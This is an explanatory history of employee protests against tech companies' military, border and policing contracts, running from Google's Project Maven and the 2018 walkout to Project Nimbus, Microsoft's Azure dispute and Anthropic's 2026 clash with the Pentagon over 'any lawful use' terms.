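AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the rest of Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an over-reliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last of these causes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed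 a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its review.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. If the military's records were out of date, the software could have worked as its makers intended and still recommended a school as a target. A person could then have approved the strike without checking, because the list was long and the system was usually right. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, and that their users might not have been able to keep up. Engineers who assume that human review will catch their system's mistakes should therefore ask how many recommendations each reviewer must check and how old the information is.

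Google had left seven years earlier, and nothing in these reports indicates that the Maven Smart System still contained Google's software. The programme kept its name, but that alone does not make the engineers who worked on the 2017 contract partly responsible for Minab. Still, the protesters had foreseen that software for sorting drone footage could become part of a system for choosing targets.

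### What the protest changed

The evidence that the protest ended Google's contract is strong. Google's sales team had expected the work to grow, and no report suggests that the Pentagon wanted to replace the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of the meeting, at which Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) also reports that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion.

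It is harder to say which part of the protest persuaded management. Journalists embarrassed the company, but they relied on employees for much of their information, and the academics supported a campaign that employees had begun. Kim was surprised by the decision and had seen colleagues becoming discouraged, so even the organisers could not tell which of their tactics was working.

The protest also deserves much of the credit for Google's policy. Greene wrote in June that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, but it signed without them. According to Fortune (2018), she had apologized for this at a staff meeting in April. Google might have published principles eventually, as many AI companies did, but it would have had less reason to mention weapons. Employees won a real restriction that lasted almost seven years, though Google decided how to interpret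 it and when to end it.

The protest did not stop Maven, and there is no good evidence that it delayed the programme. The signatories had asked only that Google leave, so on their own terms they did not fail. But for those who mainly wanted fewer people to die in drone strikes, the programme's continuation mattered more than anything Google did. The replaceability argument was largely right that Google could be replaced, since the Pentagon found other suppliers. It was less accurate about the effect on Google itself, because refusing the work changed what the company sold for several years.

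The protest may even have helped the companies that replaced Google. Tiku and De Vynck report that investors and executives in Silicon Valley's growing defence industry often describe the employees' revolt as a turning point. They have an interest in this account because it makes their companies look necessary, and wars and defence budgets probably did more for their business. Google's engineers had little influence over Maven to give up, since most of them learned of the contract only after Google signed it and managers had dismissed the first objections. This weakens the argument, available to supporters of military work, that the engineers gave up a chance to make Maven more careful.

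## The Google walkout of November 2018

On 1 November 2018, five months after Google agreed to leave Project Maven, about 20,000 of its employees and contractors walked out of their offices. They were protesting against sexual harassment, unequal pay and secrecy over misconduct. The organisers made no demands about military contracts, though people often confuse the walkout with the earlier protest against Maven. The walkout is still relevant to protests over military contracts because some of the same people took part in both and because Google treated the two kinds of demand differently.

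### A $90 million payout

A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, $90 million when he left in 2014. An employee had accused him of sexual misconduct, Google's investigators had found her claim credible, and Larry Page, then chief executive, had asked him to resign. According to The Press Democrat's reprint of the story, *Google paid top executive $90 million exit package despite sexual misconduct claims*, Google could have dismissed Rubin and paid him little or nothing, but instead paid him about $2 million a month for four years. Rubin's lawyer called the allegations "demonstrably false".

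The next day, Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at Google's subsidiary YouTube, started an online group for angry colleagues. In KTVZ's *One year after the Google walkout, key organizers reflect on the risk*, she recalls that she first shared it with a mailing list for new and expectant mothers and was thinking of something like "a day without women". Over the weekend, a core group of seven to nine organisers formed. They collected hundreds of anonymous stories through an online form while volunteers in other offices planned their own walkouts.

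The protest began in Tokyo, where about 100 people walked out at 11:10 a.m., and other offices followed at the same local time. Axios' *Go deeper* (2018) put the turnout at nearly 3,000 in New York and nearly 4,000 at Google's Californian headquarters. The organisers put the worldwide total at 20,000. Fortune (2018) calculated that this was about 20% of Google's employees, but the organisers had also counted contractors, who made up about half of Google's workforce. The share of the whole workforce that took part was therefore probably nearer 10%.

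At least four times as many people walked out as had signed the Maven letter. Walking out is bolder than signing a letter, but this walkout was less bold than it looked because management supported it. Pichai, by then the chief executive, had told staff beforehand that he supported them, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her team. Some organisers resented this support because they thought it made the protest look like a company picnic.

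### Five demands

The organisers' group, Google Walkout, set out five demands in an essay on the day of the walkout. A year later, the Los Angeles Times article *The Google walkout* (2019) compared these demands with what Google had done.

| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination cases, and let every worker bring a supporter to meetings with human resources | Ended forced arbitration for its own employees in two stages, and allowed a colleague to attend, with restrictions |
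| End inequity in pay and opportunity, and give staff data on pay gaps by gender, race and ethnicity | Repeated its diversity goals and promised diverse shortlists for senior jobs, but released no pay data in response |
| Publish a report on harassment claims, including exit packages | Agreed to an internal report on the claims it had upheld |
| Create a uniform, anonymous way to report misconduct, open to contractors | Promised to review its procedures and set up a specialist team, but relied on suppliers to run their own procedures for contract workers |
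| Have the chief diversity officer answer directly to the chief executive, and put an employee representative on the board | Left the officer's role unchanged and did not respond about the board |

The organisers' clearest success was on forced arbitration, which requires employees to take legal claims against the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Critics say this helps employers keep misconduct out of the public record. Pichai's memo of 8 November, reproduced in Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai's full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies*, made arbitration optional, but only for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault. Discrimination claims, which the organisers' demand had also covered, still had to go to an arbitrator. The organisers replied that the changes were a start but overlooked their demands about racism and discrimination, according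 to Engadget's *Google Walkout organizers* (2018).

Tanuja Gupta, a programme manager and one of the organisers, kept working with a smaller group to end forced arbitration, and they planned a trip to Washington to support a bill that would ban it nationally. A week before the trip, Google announced that it would end forced arbitration for all employee disputes from 21 March 2019, as KTVU's *Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes* (2019) reported. Google also stopped requiring employees to give up the right to bring class actions, according to ABA Journal's *Google ends mandatory arbitration of workplace disputes*. For Google's own employees, this went further than the organisers' demand, which covered only harassment and discrimination.

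The new policy excluded disputes that employees had already settled and did not extend to other Alphabet companies, such as the driverless-car company Waymo. Dice's *Google Ends Forced Arbitration for Employees and (Direct) Contractors* (2019) noted that the policy covered temporary workers whom Google employed directly. But most contract workers came through outside firms, and Google did not require those firms to change their terms.

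The timing suggests that the continued campaign mattered. A week after the walkout, with the press watching, Google limited its change to harassment and assault claims. It went further only after Gupta's group had kept up the pressure for three months. The House of Representatives passed the group's bill in September 2019, but it did not become law. In 2022 Congress passed a narrower act that lets people take sexual harassment and assault claims to court.

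Google's other concessions were smaller in practice than they sounded. The Los Angeles Times article *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019) reports that an employee could bring a colleague to a meeting with human resources, but each colleague could attend only two such meetings a year and could not ask questions. An employee whose complaint needed a third meeting might have to find another colleague and explain the complaint again. Google said the limit kept volunteers from taking on too much extra work.

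### Whittaker and Stapleton

On 22 April 2019, Stapleton and another organiser, Meredith Whittaker, accused Google in an internal letter of retaliating against them. Whittaker led a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. Ten colleagues also signed the letter, which Kowitt (2019) describes in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*.

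Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout her manager told her she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. When she complained, the manager began ignoring her, and someone told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. She wrote that Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

Whittaker's complaint concerned an outside council that Google had appointed to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,500 employees signed a letter opposing one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google disbanded the council in early April. Whittaker wrote that she then learned she could stay at Google only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now.

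Google denied retaliating against either woman. It said that it often reorganised teams as its business changed, and later that its employee relations staff had investigated both claims thoroughly and found no evidence of retaliation. An employer's investigation of itself is weak evidence, but the reversal of Stapleton's demotion does not prove her claim either, because a company may withdraw a decision to avoid a lawsuit even if it was not a reprisal. By Whittaker's own account, the change to her job followed the dispute over the council, five months after the walkout. If Google was punishing her, it may have been more for her campaigns about AI than for the walkout, and American law protects such campaigns less clearly.

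Roughly 10,000 employees watched a meeting about the allegations live or on video, according to a staff posting that Fortune (2019) quoted. Far fewer joined the sit-in that followed on 1 May. In New York a couple of hundred people took part, compared with nearly 3,000 in the walkout. Some employees may have cared less about two colleagues' jobs than about harassment, but Pichai also sent no message of support this time.

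Stapleton left in June 2019 with a severance payment. In 2026 she published a memoir of her years at Google, where colleagues had called her the "Bard of Google" for her witty staff emails, according to Defector's *Claire Stapleton Helped Write The Myth Of Google*. Whittaker left in July 2019 to work full-time at AI Now, and later became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service. In her farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, published by GoogleWalkout, she wrote that her place "at the table" had been more about the appearance of an inclusive debate than about solving problems. At least two more core organisers had left by the walkout's first anniversary.

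Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had pressed Google's managers on employees' concerns for nearly a decade, had resigned early that year. Google had given her company-wide awards for her internal activism in 2013 and 2016. She says that when she gave notice, Google pushed her to leave a month sooner and brought forward her stock grants as severance. She put $90,000 from the shares into a fund for striking workers and people who had suffered retaliation.

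### What carried over from Maven

Whittaker is the clearest link between the Maven protest and the walkout. She had campaigned against Maven and then against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google was developing in secret until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. The organisers said in a release cited by VentureBeat (2019) that Maven and Dragonfly also motivated some of the people who walked out. They later listed "Maven, to Dragonfly, to the Walkout" as a single run of collective action in a statement criticising Google's dealings with the labour board, published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Walkout for Real Change says if protections are rolled back*.

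Kowitt (2019) drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees for *Inside Google's Civil War* and found that site reliability engineers, who keep Google's most important services running, had led much of the organising. Their job is to look for weaknesses and challenge plans that seem unsafe. After a failure, they hold a "blameless postmortem", a review that establishes what went wrong without punishing anyone. They could apply this training to a drone contract or a harassment complaint with little adjustment.

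But much of the walkout's support came from outside the Maven protest. Stapleton worked in marketing, had once written cheerful announcements for the company's weekly meeting, and began organizing through a mailing list for mothers. The Rubin report appeared a year into the #MeToo movement, when women in many industries were describing harassment publicly, so it might well have led to a protest at Google even without Maven.

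The Maven protest influenced the walkout, but it also drew on earlier organising over harassment. Fong-Jones and other targets of online harassment had asked Google to stop colleagues leaking their internal comments to hostile websites, and concluded that it would not act without pressure from the press. In October 2017, before most employees had heard of Maven, they consulted Coworker.org, a group that usually helps low-paid workers organise. In June 2018, a Maven organiser quoted in Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 3* (2018) named Coworker.org among the groups that Google's employees should keep working with.

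The same organiser drew the lesson from Maven that a campaign can seem to be getting nowhere for months and then suddenly win a large concession. The campaigns also shared the tactic of "interview strikes", in which employees refused to help recruit new staff. A few took part during the Maven dispute, and more did after the retaliation claims. The walkout made the language of labour organising more respectable among engineers, some of whom had avoided it for fear of putting off well-paid colleagues. An organiser at Riot Games, a video game company where 200 people walked out in May 2019, told the Los Angeles Times that seeing the Google protest had helped them decide on a walkout.

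### Changing a workplace and giving up a customer

The law on concerted activity plainly covers protests about workplace harassment, how workers can report it and their right to sue, but may not cover a protest about a drone contract. Sharon Block, a labour specialist at Harvard Law School, told CNN that workers can find it hard to tell which protests are protected.

Google's employees were already acting on this distinction. When Fong-Jones and her colleagues spoke to Wired in January 2018, they explained to other staff that they were discussing working conditions, which the law allowed, and that they still opposed leaking information about products. The distinction became more important in August 2019, when Google issued guidelines to discourage political argument at work. The labour board had made Google tell employees that it could not block discussion of working conditions, but employees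 had no such assurance about arguments over a customer. One way to avoid this problem is to ask for information. In their letter about Dragonfly, employees wrote that "Googlers need to know what we're building", which concerns both the product and their working conditions.

Meeting a workplace demand can also cost a company less than dropping a contract. Google ended forced arbitration a month after announcing the change, without having to compensate a customer or give up sales. It might face more lawsuits, but employees could still choose arbitration. Google's sales team first expected $15 million from Maven, a sixth of the value of Rubin's exit package. Leaving Maven put more than that at risk, because Google hoped the project would lead to further Pentagon work and other government customers might come to see the company as unreliable.

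Employees also agree more easily about harassment. Hardly anyone at Google would have defended the Rubin payout in front of colleagues, and Porat could join the walkout without opposing anything the company sold. Military contracts have sincere defenders, and so did Dragonfly, since some employees supported a return to China. Pichai backed the walkout in advance, but later in 2018 he said of Maven, "We don't run the company by referendum", and added that he had listened to the people who actually build AI.

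After Google left Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers, but when Google stopped forcing its employees into arbitration, no competitor could force them back. The people the organisers wanted to help were better off at once. The replaceability argument therefore has much less force against a workplace demand, at least for the workers the demand covers.

Employees protesting a contract do have one advantage, because a handful of specialists can withhold work the customer needs. According to an account by a Tech Workers Coalition member in the socialist journal Notes from Below, key engineers refused early in 2018 to work on a security feature that isolates computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to pursue classified military work, and the boycott stopped its development. Forced arbitration didn't depend on engineers' work in this way, so its opponents had to rely on numbers,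 publicity and lobbying.

But some workplace demands are expensive or difficult to grant. Google did not release the pay data, which could have exposed it to claims for higher wages, and it ignored the request for a seat on the board, which Fong-Jones told Kowitt was her biggest disappointment. An employee representative could have questioned future exit packages and asked about the next military contract before Google signed it. Although framed as a workplace demand, a board seat would have given employees some of the influence over Google's choice of customers that the Maven protesters wanted.

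Some employees then considered forming a union. A conventional union would have needed to win a majority vote in a workforce with median pay of almost $200,000, and its bargaining would have centred on working conditions. Others preferred a "solidarity union", which has no collective bargaining agreement but can campaign on any issue its members choose, including what the company builds and sells. In January 2021, just over 400 people launched the Alphabet Workers Union on that model and opened it to contractors as well as employees.

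## Protests over cloud, border-enforcement and policing contracts

Employees who object to a cloud contract often know only the customer, whereas those who opposed Project Maven could also name the project and the software they wanted Google to stop building. Their managers may not know much more, because cloud suppliers promise not to look at what customers store. In 2025 Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud platform. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told staff that nobody had opened the customer's files. The investigators used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses and in which country, but not whether the files are payrolls or recordings of phone calls. Employees therefore struggle to prove misuse, and managers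 can truthfully say they have not seen any.

Engineers who run general cloud services also have less military work they can refuse to do. Early in 2018, a few Google engineers delayed the company's classified work by refusing to build one security feature. A team that runs a storage service for thousands of customers has no military component to refuse. The company could still close one customer's account without affecting the others, but only if its contract allows this.

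### Border agents, police and soldiers

In June 2018, the month Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Employees at several companies looked into whether their employers were contributing to the separations.

Microsoft had a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants. In January it had boasted that its Azure cloud service could help the agency speed up facial recognition. More than 100 employees, and eventually several hundred, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel the contract and turn away customers who violate human rights law. Nadella called the family separations cruel, but replied that ICE used Microsoft's cloud for email, calendars, messaging and documents. His description may well have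 been accurate, but an agency also needs email to organise family separations. Microsoft kept the contract.

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers and staff, sold its products to Customs and Border Protection, partly for use in recruiting. More than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to re-examine the contract. He replied that the agency was not using Salesforce's products to separate families. The company kept the contract and set up an office for the ethical use of technology. It also offered $250,000 to RAICES, a Texas charity that gives migrants legal help, but the charity refused it while the contract lasted.

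The dispute at Amazon was mainly about policing. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that police in Orlando and a sheriff's office in Oregon were using Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. Employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, which supplied ICE. An anonymous organiser later said the letter had 450 signatures. Andy Jassy, who then ran the cloud business, told staff that customers who used Rekognition to violate people's rights would lose access to it. Amazon kept selling it to police until June 2020, when it announced a one-year pause. The pause did not cover armies, and Amazon later extended it indefinitely. The announcement came about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and two days after IBM gave up selling facial recognition,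 so the employees' letter is unlikely to have been the immediate cause.

Microsoft's other dispute concerned HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on what the wearer sees. In November 2018 the company won a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt it for the US Army, which wanted soldiers to detect and engage enemies faster. The following February, at least 50 employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an outside ethics board. They pointed out that many engineers had worked on HoloLens believing it would help architects and surgeons. Nadella answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies to protect freedom. Microsoft had already told staff that anyone uncomfortable with military work could seek a transfer. In 2021 the Army agreed to spend up to $22 billion on the headsets,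 but after years of technical problems Microsoft handed the programme to the weapons company Anduril in 2025.

Clarifai, a New York start-up that makes image-recognition software, also worked on Maven. Its founder, Matt Zeiler, defended the project as a way to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. In early 2019 Liz O'Sullivan wrote to him on behalf of worried colleagues to ask whether their work would be used in autonomous weapons. Zeiler told a staff meeting that it probably would, and argued that such weapons would be more accurate than human operators. O'Sullivan resigned, and Clarifai continued its military work.

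None of these letters ended a contract at the time. The general-purpose nature of cloud services cannot explain every failure, because the headset and Clarifai's work on Maven were as specific as anything at Google. The Salesforce and Microsoft letters also drew a smaller share of staff than Google's Maven letter, which roughly 5% signed. About 2% signed at Salesforce and well under 1% at Microsoft.

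### What Google and Amazon agreed to under Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry and armed forces. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that arms manufacturers had to use it too. Google expected its new Israeli data centre to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and drug companies, which is more than 200 times what its sales team first expected from Maven.

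The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report that warned Google, before it bid, that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how its customer used the software and could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning tools from the Israeli military. Google nonetheless made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

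Israeli officials also appear to have written the contract with protest in mind. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, republished by The Wire and drawing on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, officials worried that the companies might cut off services because of a foreign court order or demands from employees or shareholders. The contract therefore forbids Google and Amazon to suspend services, even if Israel breaches the companies' rules. A supplier that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Microsoft reportedly lost the bidding partly because its rivals were willing to accept such conditions.

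According to the leaked documents, a company must also warn Israel if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israel's data and keep the order secret. The company does this by sending Israel a payment based on the dialling code of that court's country, so an Italian order (+39) would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels. Google said it was false to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and Israel's finance ministry denied compelling companies to break the law.

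Employees who wanted Google to repeat what it had done over Maven faced a further problem. Google let the Maven contract expire in 2018, but it probably cannot simply wait for Nimbus to end. Nimbus runs for an initial seven years, and according to a second internal report, Israel could extend it to as many as 23, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". Google could break the contract and pay the penalties, or decline to sell Israel anything beyond it.

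### The sit-ins and the dismissals

Employees at both companies had objected to Nimbus from the start. In October 2021, about 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees backed an anonymous public letter against it, and the No Tech for Apartheid campaign formed to oppose the contract too. The campaign became much more urgent after October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and Israel began its assault on Gaza.

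On 16 April 2024, dozens of Google employees held hours-long sit-ins at company offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to drop Nimbus and protect its Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Police arrested nine of them for trespassing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week’s Gaza protest* (2024), Google dismissed 28 people that week and more the following Monday. The organisers counted more than 50 dismissals in all. Google confirmed the second round but gave no number.

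The organisers said that Google had dismissed bystanders to the sit-ins. Google said it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that each person was directly involved in disruption, and that some took longer to identify because they had worn masks and no badges. Hasan Ibraheem, one of those dismissed, said that Google paid its staff "enough to not think too much" about what it was doing. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Six years earlier, the company had held three long meetings for staff to argue about Maven.

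Google's defence of the contract has hardly changed since. Google says that Israeli ministries have agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" that concern weapons or intelligence. KQED reported that Pichai has also described Nimbus as a finance ministry tender.

These statements could be accurate and still leave out most of what the protesters wanted to know. According to the internal reports, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, the domestic security service, while a separate contract covers classified work. Google did not answer questions about its involvement in the classified contract. "Directed at" describes a contract's purpose but does not limit its use. The Intercept (2024) found that an "adjusted" policy negotiated with Israel applies instead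 of Google's general terms of service. Google thought Israel was unlikely to violate the acceptable use policy, which the company treated as a rule against things like computer viruses and sexual images. No outsider has seen the adjusted terms, so they might contain limits that the leaks do not mention.

### Nimbus in late 2026

Nimbus was still running in November 2026, when The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The military wanted to use Rekognition, the service Amazon's employees had protested in 2018. The Jerusalem Post summarised the findings in *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Early in the war, the military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages as well as suspected militants.

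Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, but the military reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. If so, Amazon did not need to inspect customers' files to learn of the upload.

Outside pressure has achieved little more than the sit-ins did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to both companies in 2024. More than a year and a half later, it reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply but taken no meaningful action. Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how customers use its products for surveillance and military purposes. Such proposals have little chance at Alphabet because Google's two founders control most of the votes. Individual employees, including Sofia Liguori, still leave over Nimbus, but the organisers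 have changed their strategy. Gabi Schubiner of No Tech for Apartheid told Lazare that community pressure can win some concessions, but that large cloud contracts will change only when enough employees can resist from inside and probably withhold their labour.

### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft employees began a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, in 2024 to demand that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. That October, Microsoft dismissed two members, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, over a campus vigil they had organised, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024).

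The protests grew more disruptive in 2025. Employees interrupted speeches at Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April and at its developer conference in May, and lost their jobs. Between those events, Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August The Guardian reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

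Protesters then set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and on 26 August seven people occupied Smith's office. TechCentral reported that two were current employees and the rest were former employees and people from outside the company. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reported 25 arrests in eight days. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week, two of them for the sit-in, which it called a "break-in". The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* reported that the other two had also protested on company premises.

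On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Covington had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

The practical effect was probably small. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials quoted anonymously in the local press said that Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up the data. These officials had an interest in playing down the loss, but intelligence sources also told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon. The Nimbus contract bars Amazon from doing what Microsoft did. No Azure for Apartheid called the decision the "first domino" but complained that it left most of Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military untouched.

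Senior people at Microsoft Israel then left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) announced that Alon Haimovich, the subsidiary's head, would step down on 31 May to pursue a new career in AI. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft France would now manage the subsidiary. The campaigners said Microsoft had fired him, and counted this as a victory. They also accused Microsoft of scapegoating a few individuals, and Nasr said that people at the highest levels of the company had known about the work and approved it.

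Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to review existing ones when circumstances change. Employees can now report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. These changes would have helped someone in Nasr's position raise a concern, but they give employees no say in the decision. The ministry can still buy Microsoft's software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation.

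The campaign continued that month, when protesters in kayaks demonstrated in San Francisco Bay during the company's conference. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* reported that a data-centre worker in Italy had resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues. In August, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the organisers of the encampment were still making their original demand.

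### Employees, journalists or investors?

The dates suggest that the Guardian's reporting was the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision. More than a year of protest had helped to produce a review that cleared the company. The Guardian's article led to a second review within nine days, before the encampment and the sit-in, and services ended about seven weeks after publication. Smith thanked the newspaper and explained that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its promises to customers. He did not mention the protests. His silence is weak evidence, since he had good reason not to credit people who had occupied his office, but his explanation is consistent with the limits on what cloud suppliers can see.

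The Guardian's investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence. Employees who gave journalists information therefore seem to have achieved more than those who interrupted speeches, although the protests may have persuaded the sources to talk. Smith addressed his announcement to employees and wrote that he knew many of them cared about the subject. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to publish a second reassuring review and drop the matter.

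There is less evidence that investors influenced Microsoft. The company listed shareholders, along with employees and the public, among those who had raised concerns. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced in November 2025 that it would vote for a shareholder proposal on human rights risks, but Microsoft had turned off the services two months earlier.

Microsoft may have been more worried about the law. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the company was alarmed because the recordings were on servers in Europe, which exposed it to European Union law. EFF, Amnesty International and three other human rights groups also wrote to Microsoft in May 2026 to demand the investigation's findings, shortly before news of Haimovich's departure.

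The same journalists exposed Google's and Amazon's work for Israel, and employees protested at both companies, but neither is known to have withdrawn any service. The protests were quieter at Amazon than at Microsoft, but not at Google. The clearest difference from Microsoft is that its ordinary commercial terms let it suspend a customer, while the Nimbus contract does not let Google or Amazon do so.

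### Colleagues who disagreed

Employees who supported these contracts have said little in public, so their objections to the protests are known mostly through managers and surveys. Google's head of security wrote after the 2024 sit-ins that the protesters had impeded colleagues' work and made some of them feel threatened. Quartz reported that Google's investigation had used details from coworkers. Those coworkers may have objected only to the disruption, and some may have disliked Nimbus too.

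There is better evidence of support for equipping soldiers. In the Georgetown experiment, some AI professionals were willing to work on combat headsets for American troops, and Microsoft's Army contract was for almost exactly that product. Some Microsoft employees probably shared their view, and could fairly complain that a letter signed by fewer than 1% of their colleagues did not represent the engineers' views.

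Supporters of the Israeli contracts can cite uses that the protesters seldom mention. Microsoft gave Israel emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack, and says it approved some requests and refused others. It also helps defend the country against cyberattacks, and Smith assured staff that this work would continue. An engineer with a relative among the hostages might see a demand to cut off every service as a demand to abandon the hostages. The protesters could answer that Microsoft stopped one use and kept others, although they had demanded a complete break.

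Some employees may have protected the contract by saying nothing. According to IHRB, Microsoft's first review cleared the company "partly because those who knew most told the least". These employees may have believed they owed more loyalty to their country's army than to their employer, or their security clearances may have forbidden them to talk. Microsoft has since promised to review how it manages such clearances outside the United States.

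## Protests over general-purpose AI models on classified military networks

Employees who opposed Project Maven or Project Nimbus wanted their companies to give up a contract, but much of the 2026 argument over general-purpose models was about contract wording. The Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted, and employees at OpenAI and Google protested.

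### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts, describes how the relationship broke down. By January 2026 Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence with Claude, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

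In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. This position would have done little to satisfy engineers who oppose all military work, since it left Claude available for hacking and for spying on foreigners. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

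Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the law. A better model might remove the first objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

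Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would not give any of them a veto. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. that Friday. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

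Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation in March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems.

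### Two laws and two rulings

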